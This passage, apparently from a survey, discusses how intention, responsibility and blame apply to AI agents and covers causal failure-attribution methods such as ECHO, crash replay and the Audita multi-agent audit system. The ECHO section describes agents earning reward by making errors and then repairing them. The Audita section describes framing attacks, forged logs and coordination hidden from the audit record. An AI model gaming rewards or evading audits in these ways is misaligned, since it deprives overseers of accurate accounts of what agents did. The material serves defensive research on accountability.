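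The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, another that supports two schools and five clinics, or nothing. He values schools and clinics equally and chooses the first programme. If the five schools were guaranteed support whatever he chose, he would switch to the second programme for the extra clinic, so the test implies that he intended to help only schools. If funding nothing is the only alternative, the test implies that he intended to help both, which is more natural. As in accounts of harm, somebody has to choose what to compare the action with.

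Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man, and the impact stops it before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intended to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, the agent intended to kill him.

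An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that occurs. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends only the best of the results it considers possible. They admit that this works badly when the best result is unlikely, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to.

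*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds a more serious fault in this last step. In its example, an algorithm tries to get a user to watch something. The best result would be for the user to fall asleep, but the algorithm can't influence whether that happens. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep. The paper proposes that an agent intends the particular outcomes that give it a reason for its choice, whether or not they are the best possible.

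### Beckers's definition of responsibility

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines responsibility so that the agent remains responsible even when the outcome seems certain. Beckers regards responsibility as necessary for blame, but judging blame would also require us to consider the harm done, the cost of the alternatives and possibly the agent's intention.

An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and there was an alternative for which, by the agent's own beliefs, one of these statements is true:

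- The outcome would have been less likely.
- The outcome would have been equally likely, but the agent would have been less likely to cause it.

The camper who is sure that the pyromaniac will strike satisfies the second condition. A forest fire is certain either way, but the camper will cause it only by camping unsafely. Beckers's own example is a firing squad whose members each know that the others will shoot. Under a definition based only on the probability of death, none of them is responsible, which he finds unacceptable.

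The philosophers Braham and van Hees ask only whether the agent kept down its probability of causing the outcome. Beckers shows why this question should come second, using the example of an assassin who can turn on a switch that guarantees a bomb will explode. If he leaves it off, the bomb explodes only if his colleague turns on another switch, which he thinks has a probability of 0.6. In that case, leaving his own switch off activates an extra detonator and so counts as a cause of the explosion. Turning his switch on causes the explosion only if his colleague's switch is off. His probability of causing the explosion is therefore 0.4 if he turns on his switch and 0.6 if he doesn't, so an assassin who wanted only to avoid being a cause would turn it on and guarantee the explosion.

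Beckers also rejects the modified HP definition of cause, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. He adapts the case of the unused gun so that the killer shoots only if the man holding that gun does not. Under the modified definition, loading the unused gun is then part of a cause of the prisoner's death, because the prisoner would have lived if that gun had been empty and its holder had tried to shoot. Beckers thinks loading it did not cause the death.

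Beckers's preferred definition counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome, or if a chain of such links connects it to the outcome. Unsafe camping is enough by itself to burn the forest, so it is a cause even if the pyromaniac lights a fire at the same moment. On its own, this rule is too broad. It would also make safe camping a cause of the pyromaniac's fire, because camping safely leaves the forest standing, and a standing forest together with a pyromaniac guarantees a fire. Beckers therefore adds that there must be an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. Unsafe camping would have caused the fire along part of that path, so safe camping is not a cause.

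Beckers measures the degree of responsibility by comparing the agent's action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. The degree is how much the action raises the probability of the outcome, plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. The camper who is sure about the pyromaniac has a degree of 0 + α, and the one who thinks there is a 10% chance that the forest is dry has a degree of 0.1 + 0.1α. Someone still has to choose α, which determines how much of the penalty the agent receives in Herlau's central case.

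Beckers finds some support for his measure of responsibility in experiments on how people judge it. Suppose two assassins both shoot, either bullet is enough to kill, and one of them usually shoots while the other almost never does. The reliable assassin expected to act alone, so he believed his shot would make a large difference. The reluctant one expected the other to shoot too, so he believed his own shot would make almost no difference. Beckers's measure makes the reliable assassin more responsible, and people agree. If both bullets are needed to kill, the measure and people both hold the reluctant assassin more responsible.

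The condition that the outcome must be equally likely is a weak point. Suppose smoke from the camper's fire has a 1% chance of alerting a ranger who saves the forest and catches the pyromaniac. Camping unsafely then lowers the probability that the forest burns from 1 to 0.99. Neither condition holds, so the camper does not count as responsible for the fire, even if he camped there only because it was easier.

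### Judging intention from behaviour

Both of these accounts require the agent's beliefs, and the test for intention also requires its utilities. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes joint work from 2023, looks for evidence of intention in the agent's policy alone. The method treats the task as a Markov decision process and calculates three probabilities of reaching a harmful state from the present one: the highest that any permitted policy could give, *P*max, the lowest, *P*min, and the one that the agent's own policy gives, *P*. It then defines

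agency = *P*max − *P*min,

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

If a driver could make the probability of a collision anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the agency is 0.4, the width of that range, which measures how much the driver's choices matter. If the actual policy makes the probability 0.4, the intention quotient is 0.75, because 0.4 is three quarters of the way from the lowest probability to the highest. A higher quotient means the driver's choices favour a collision more. To judge a whole sequence of states, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to states with more agency.

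Cano Córdoba applies the method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and a puddle made braking less effective. The car was programmed to drive to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if possible. The thesis sets its thresholds in advance. A verdict requires an average agency of at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of at most 0.25 counts as evidence against it. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

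The quotient for the collision was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18, because on a slippery road with a blocked view the car could do little to cause or prevent a collision. This was not enough for a verdict, so the method generated variations on the accident, with a drier road, a clear view or a more careless pedestrian, and calculated what the same policy would do in each. Cano Córdoba repeated the analysis for two other drivers.

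| Driver | Versions of the accident examined | Average agency | Average intention quotient | Evidence of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | No verdict |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against |

These results match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers, which shows that the method can work when the model is right and the policies are simple. None of the drivers learned its policy. Cano Córdoba notes that a proper validation would compare the measure with people's judgements.

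The intention quotient can be as high for a side effect as for an aim. Suppose there is no pyromaniac, and an agent always camps at the easy, unsafe site because it has no penalty for fires. The probability of a fire is 1 under its policy and could have been 0, so its intention quotient is 1, the same as an arsonist's. Averaging over variations of the scenario can separate the two, but only if someone thinks to include a variation in which they would act differently. For example, if the easy site is moved onto bare rock, the agent still camps there, while the arsonist looks for dry trees. If half the cases are of this kind, the agent's average falls to 0.5 and the arsonist's stays at 1.

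The pyromaniac causes a problem here too. If he is certain to burn the forest eventually, *P*max and *P*min are both 1, so the agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined. Defining the harmful state as the *agent* having burned the forest fixes this, and Herlau's method separates the two fires in the same way.

### Whether an artificial agent can be blamed

These definitions are useful only if a learning agent has beliefs, intentions and control in the relevant sense. The best argument that it does is that the definitions require only a set of possible actions, probabilities for what might happen and, for intention, a utility function. A reinforcement learning agent can have all of these in a form that we can inspect, whereas we cannot inspect a person's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not really "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes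 considerable effort. Beckers sets aside the question of free will and treats any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under its control.

However, many learning agents do not store beliefs and preferences separately. If the value of unsafe camping in a Q-learning table is 5 points lower than it would otherwise be, the agent may have learned from a 5% chance of a fire with a 100-point penalty, or from a guaranteed 5-point loss due to bad weather. The formula for blameworthiness requires this distinction, which the table does not record. Herlau's agent comes closer to making it because it has a causal model and separate estimates of how likely each cause is, but its designer supplied the model.

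Random exploration also makes blame difficult to judge. Herlau's agents make some random choices during training. If one of these burns the forest, the choice was under the agent's control by Beckers's condition, because the program was working correctly. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent expected no alternative to be better, so the same choice is unintended if the agent already valued safe camping more highly. It seems odd to blame the agent for a random choice when its designer decided how often it should make one.

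This suggests the strongest argument for blaming people instead. Developers choose the agent's reward, possible actions and training situations, and users decide where to send it. An agent trained only in damp forests is ignorant of dry ones, but unlike the doctor, it never had a warning it could have read. A user who sends it into a forest during a drought may know more about the danger than the agent does.

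We can apply the formula for blameworthiness to the developer. Suppose a developer thinks that an agent has a 2% chance of burning down a forest, and that a test in dry conditions would reduce this to 0.2%. If the test costs 10 points and *N* is 100, the developer's blameworthiness for skipping it is 0.018 × 0.9, or about 0.016. If the developer should have known from reports about similar agents that the risk was 30%, and the test would have reduced it to 3%, the blameworthiness is about 0.24.

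We often can't judge the developer without first analysing the agent. Cano Córdoba argues that manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally should meet a higher standard than those whose agents cause it negligently or by accident, which requires a way to tell these cases apart. The developer may also have had no reason to foresee what the agent learned. In that case the developer's blameworthiness is close to 0, and blaming people still leaves a gap in responsibility.

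This reply supports using the definitions as evidence, but it does not show that the agent itself deserves moral criticism. Skill at judging blame would not show that either, because a model that can recognise intention in a character does not necessarily have intentions of its own. Yu and colleagues tested 32 language models on thousands of questions about who was responsible or to blame in short stories. The models partly agreed with human judgements, and larger models agreed more. The researchers also found internal signals for some of the five considerations.

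Cano Córdoba gives an example in which an agent's behaviour suggests a different intention from its beliefs. A self-driving car misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80, so it accelerates to 80 km/h in slow areas. Judged by its behaviour, it speeds intentionally, but inspecting its beliefs would show that it is trying to obey the limit. Other road users face the same danger whether or not the car intends to speed. The distinction matters to the manufacturer because it shows whether the fault is in how the car reads signs or in what it was built to do.

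## Tracing harm to actions in working systems

After most failures, investigators have only a log of what each part of the system did and perhaps a simulator that can rerun the events. They can't look for the fault in the system's beliefs, as the manufacturer of a car that misreads speed limit signs can. In 2026, several research groups applied ideas from actual causation to failures of software agents, self-driving cars and teams of robots. They tested their methods on benchmark tasks and in simulations, and none has yet reported investigating a real accident.

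### What a single log leaves open

Suppose an agent's log records two errors and a failed task. Either error alone may have been enough to cause the failure, or both may have been needed. *Of Errors and Echoes* demonstrates that the log fits both explanations. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be 1 if the first and second errors occurred, and let *F* be 1 if the task failed. If either error is enough, *F* = max(*E*₁, *E*₂), and the task still fails when only the first error is corrected. If both are needed, *F* = min(*E*₁, *E*₂), and correcting the first error prevents the failure. Both equations give *F* = 1 when both errors occur, which matches the log.

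The dry forest and the wetter forest differ in the same way, so a log showing two fires and a burnt forest is not enough to determine anyone's degree of responsibility. A run with only one of the errors would settle the question. This problem is therefore easier than non-identifiable counterfactuals, which no number of ordinary runs can settle.

### Assigning errors to steps

*Of Errors and Echoes* presents ECHO, a method for training language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. ECHO divides the penalty for a shared failure equally among the responsible steps, without determining which equation is right. The paper describes equal shares as a neutral convention.

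ECHO identifies more carefully which steps are responsible at all. In the paper's example, a customer asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card.

| Step | What the agent does | How ECHO classifies it | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B | New error | Half of the penalty for the wrong item |
| 2 | Checks the stock of item B before any mismatch is visible | Inherited consequence | None |
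| 3 | Keeps item B after the mismatch becomes visible | Missed correction | Half of the penalty for the wrong item |
| 4 | Switches back to item A | Successful correction | Limited credit |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | A separate penalty |

A second language model reads the whole run to find possible errors and their consequences. It then judges up to eight steps separately, using only what the agent had seen by that step. This keeps it from blaming the agent at step 2 for ignoring information that first appeared at step 3. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition of cause also depends on what an agent knew at each step, but they use a replay, while ECHO uses a language model's judgement.

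The credit for repairing an error is at most half the penalty for making it, because otherwise the agent could earn reward by making mistakes and then fixing them. The paper concedes that this limit doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the same model parameters affect both how often the agent makes errors and how often it repairs them. If an adjustment to them affects repairs more than four times as strongly as errors, training can still make errors more common.

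Two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, were trained with ECHO on 92 simulated customer-service tasks. At each size, the trained model scored highest on five of six benchmarks. The larger model's score on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations, rose from 26.4% to 40.6%, though the best rival scored 40.2%.

The rivals had different training, so comparing ECHO with other ways of rewarding the same model is more informative. On τ²-Bench, ECHO scored 9.5 points higher than training on the final result alone, but only 2.8 points higher than penalising just the first error. Most of the gain therefore came from penalising individual errors rather than from dividing responsibility carefully. On a test of function calling, ECHO's lead over the best simple rule was larger, at 4.4 points. These results show that the labels are useful for training,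 but not that they are all correct.

### Rerunning a crash

An investigator can use a simulator to remove a suspected cause and see what happens. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems in which computers control physical machines. Its example is a simulated car, steered by a neural network, that crashes on a track with obstacles.

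The causal model has a variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is in its original place and 0 if it is absent. The track's shape stays fixed. The simulator replaces the structural equations, so solving the model means running the car again. The outcome variable is 1 if the same crash happens.

To decide what counts as the same crash, Elimelech and colleagues have to settle how fragile the event is, in Lewis's sense. If every crash counted as the same, they could remove an obstacle, watch the car hit a different one and conclude that nothing had changed. If the car had to follow exactly the same path, any tiny change would produce a different crash. They suggest treating two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. The obstacle it hit is then always a cause, because the same crash couldn't happen without it.

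An explanation, in their sense, is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone. It can include only obstacles that the car observed before it crashed. With 15 such obstacles there are 32,768 possible sets, so the faster of their two algorithms relies on sampling:

1. Remove obstacles at random, for example 200 times, and run the simulator each time.
2. Whenever the crash changes, record the removed obstacles as a candidate cause. Discard any candidate that contains a smaller one.
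3. Give each obstacle a degree of responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest candidate that includes it.
4. Starting with an empty track, add the obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again. Then look for a smaller set among them.

The sampled degrees can be wrong. Suppose obstacle 1 matters and obstacle 2 does not. If the samples include a run with both obstacles removed but no run with only obstacle 1 removed, obstacle 2 gets a degree of 1/2. This mistake only slows the search, because the simulator checks the final explanation. It would be more serious if someone used the degrees to assign blame.

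In tests on 32 crashes, this method always found an explanation as small as the one from an exhaustive search. With 15 obstacles on the track and 200 samples, it needed a median of 399 simulator runs, compared with 1,152 for the exhaustive search. With 6 obstacles, the exhaustive search needed only 64 runs, so sampling was not worthwhile.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, argue that removing obstacles is too crude a test. In one of their crashes, removing any of five obstacles would have changed the outcome, so all five had a degree of responsibility of 1. They therefore move obstacles by random amounts and define an obstacle's responsibility as

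1/(1 + *d*),

where *d* is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that would have avoided the original crash. The five obstacles then score 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the first three are the ones that reproduce the crash by themselves. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and a score of 0.36 to about 1.8.

This resembles Touborg's idea that an event is insecure if a small change would have prevented it, and it supplies the unit that her account lacks. But the score depends on which unit the investigator picks. The same change scores 0.91 when written as 0.1 metres and 0.09 when written as 10 centimetres. The obstacles rank the same in either unit, which is enough for guiding a search but not for setting a penalty. Herlau's ratio of waiting times does not depend on the unit. Yaacov and colleagues also describe the older degree of responsibility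 as the special case in which *d* counts the changed variables. That isn't quite right, because a single changed variable would then score 1/2 instead of 1.

They tested the method on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles each. The weighted ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the unweighted one. It also covered all the possible explanations of a crash earlier in 74 of 75 settings, and tied in the other. However, the unweighted method only removed obstacles, whereas the weighted one moved them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

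Neither study can show whether the car was to blame, because both consider only obstacles as possible causes and the same neural network drives the car in every run. A crash might happen because the network drives badly or because no driver could have got through the gap. To find out which, an investigator would have to change the car's actions or replace its driver.

### Auditing a team of agents

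Du and Chen (2026) analyse actions directly in *Audita*, which presents a system of the same name for examining accidents involving teams of software agents, robots and human supervisors. Every message between team members is digitally signed and records its sender, its content, the earlier messages the sender was acting on, and the change the sender means to make in the world.

The operator also registers each team member's duties in advance. For example, a supervisor may have a duty to stop a robot when a person comes near. If the supervisor sends no stop command, the missing command becomes a variable in the causal model, so an omission can be a cause.

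After an accident, the operator defines the harm as a condition that became true at some moment, such as a person being within half a metre of a robot. Audita then works as follows:

1. It traces the references between messages backwards from the harm to collect everything that may have led to it.
2. It discards any message whose intended effect did not happen or did not contribute to the harm. Du and Chen call this step the production gate.
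3. It applies the modified HP definition to the remaining messages and missing commands, and finds every minimal cause.
4. It gives each cause a grade of 1 divided by the number of variables in the cause and its contingency together. Each team member gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.
5. It reruns the events without the suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

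In all the accident types that Du and Chen study, removing a message can never bring about the harm. This means that nothing else needs to be held fixed, as with fault trees made of "and" and "or" gates, so the grade is 1 divided by the size of the cause.

Suppose two planners each send an unsafe order that would cause an accident by itself. A dispatcher passes the orders on, and a robot carries them out. Each planner gets a grade of 1/2 because the other's order would have caused the accident anyway. The dispatcher and the robot each get 1 because the accident could not have happened without them. It would be absurd to blame them twice as much as the planners, so Audita marks anyone who faithfully passed on an instruction as a *conduit*. The mark doesn't change the grade, but it shows that the error came from elsewhere.

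Audita also classifies a team member as culpable only if it both caused the harm and breached a duty. The second condition protects agents from being framed. An attacker can issue a harmful command only when the victim sends its usual message, so that the victim's harmless message passes the but-for test and gets a grade of 1. Du and Chen simulated two attacks of this general kind in 600 incidents. The victim's grade rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable.

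Herlau's method has no such protection. The victim's message is an actual cause of the harm, and the victim could have delayed it, so the victim's timing-based blame would be 1. An agent trained this way could learn to stop sending useful messages because someone else had exploited them.

The protection depends on the quality of the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard for a breach but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

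### What Audita's tests measured

One set of tests used a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked on each problem, and an aggregator combined their answers. Du and Chen introduced faults and, for each method, added up the differences between its degrees of responsibility and the correct ones. The correct degrees came from Chockler and Halpern's measure combined with the registered duties.

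In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. (The paper puts this share at 95–98% across its three sets of problems, but its counts include 43 out of 47, which is 91%.) A method that names only one cause will therefore almost always miss another.

Audita's average error was 0.159 without access to the right answers. The error was 0.223 for Shapley values, 0.408 for a plain but-for test that removed one message at a time, and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Without the duties, Audita's error was also 0.408, so on these problems the modified HP definition was no more accurate than the but-for test, and the duties accounted for all of Audita's advantage over it.

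The other tests used CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents. The table gives the errors for its main types.

| Type of incident | Audita | Removing one message at a time | Language model that reads the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, either of which is enough | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two similar commands, one of which had no effect | 0 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| A dangerous command that someone stopped in time, then a harmful one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
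| A missing stop command | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An error passed along a chain | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Audita's perfect scores show that the program calculates what it should, but not that the definition is right, because a separate program used the same definition to calculate the correct answers. Du and Chen based most of the incident types on 42 public records of robot accidents. They took the first type from the literature on law and causation, because none of the 42 accidents had two causes that were each sufficient on its own.

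The third row is easier than the pyromaniac example because the dangerous command had already failed and no backup would have caused the harm later. Removing one message at a time therefore also gives the right answer.

In 300 accidents that nobody caused, Audita never blamed anyone. Language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions listed "none" as a possible answer.

Searching for causes is an NP-hard problem, and the search is slow. It took 0.02 seconds with 2 candidate messages, 0.92 seconds with 8, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. Each extra candidate roughly doubles the time, so 20 candidates would take more than an hour. That may be acceptable for investigating one accident, but it is far too slow for calculating a penalty after every training episode.

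### Whether the time of the harm matters

None of these systems scores how much sooner an action made the harm happen. ECHO uses only the order of the steps and what the agent could see at each step. The first car study excludes obstacles that the car had not yet observed, but it would treat a crash into the same obstacle a minute later as the same crash. Audita records when the harm occurs and how severe it is then, but it can't handle harm that builds up gradually without crossing a threshold.

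In Audita, an action can still be a cause of harm because of its timing. In one scenario, a supervisor stops a robot to avoid a hazard and then lets it continue. The delay brings the robot into the path of a person walking back, so the stop command is a cause of the accident. A version of the production gate that discarded all stop commands missed causes like this.

In the pyromaniac example, if the agent burns the forest first, the record contains no fire by the pyromaniac. Audita's robot simulator removes the suspected command and keeps the rest of the record, so the forest survives, as it does in Herlau's small causal model, and the agent gets a grade of 1. If the rerun instead let the pyromaniac burn the forest later, removing the command would not lower the risk of a fire, and Audita would report no cause.

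An operator could avoid this by setting a deadline for the harm, but it would be better to use the rerun to measure how much sooner the fire came. Herlau's agent could only estimate the difference by guessing what would happen after the episode.

### The evidence an audit needs

The log has to be genuine. Du and Chen tested the same forgeries on Audita's signed record and on an unsigned copy. The forged messages had no effect on the signed record, but they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts on the unsigned copy. Signatures can't prevent someone from deleting messages, but they can reveal that messages are missing. If someone deletes one of the two planners' orders, Audita reports the other planner's grade as between 1/2 and 1, because the remaining evidence doesn't show whether that planner acted alone.

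The log also has to cover every way the agents influence one another. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to channels outside the record, an average of 0.157 of the responsibility was missing from the results, although Audita still assigned no blame wrongly. To judge what an agent should have known, as ECHO does, an auditor needs a record of what the agent could observe at each step.

For an exact rerun, the auditor needs the same model weights, software versions and random seeds. Even the load on the computer matters, because processing several requests at once can change the order of rounding and therefore the output. Users of a commercial model that runs on someone else's servers can't control these things, so they have to repeat the run many times and compare how often the harm occurs. Du and Chen's formula requires about 880 runs with the suspected cause and 880 without it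 to estimate both risks to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Audita loses most of its advantage when a failed task can't be rerun. On 184 logs of such tasks, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while language models that read the same logs did so 41.3% to 51.1% of the time.

A simulator must also model the world correctly. An auditor should first check that it reproduces the original harm, and Audita stops if an exact rerun does not match the record. But this check is not enough, since the equations for the dry forest and the wetter forest would both pass. A wrong replay can still look convincing, as it did with Oberst and Sontag's sepsis model.

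A solver may follow every rule, reason consistently and still get a wrong answer that leads to harm. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record, even a perfect one, can catch every such error and also clear everyone who did their duty. To catch them all, the auditor would have to know the right answer.
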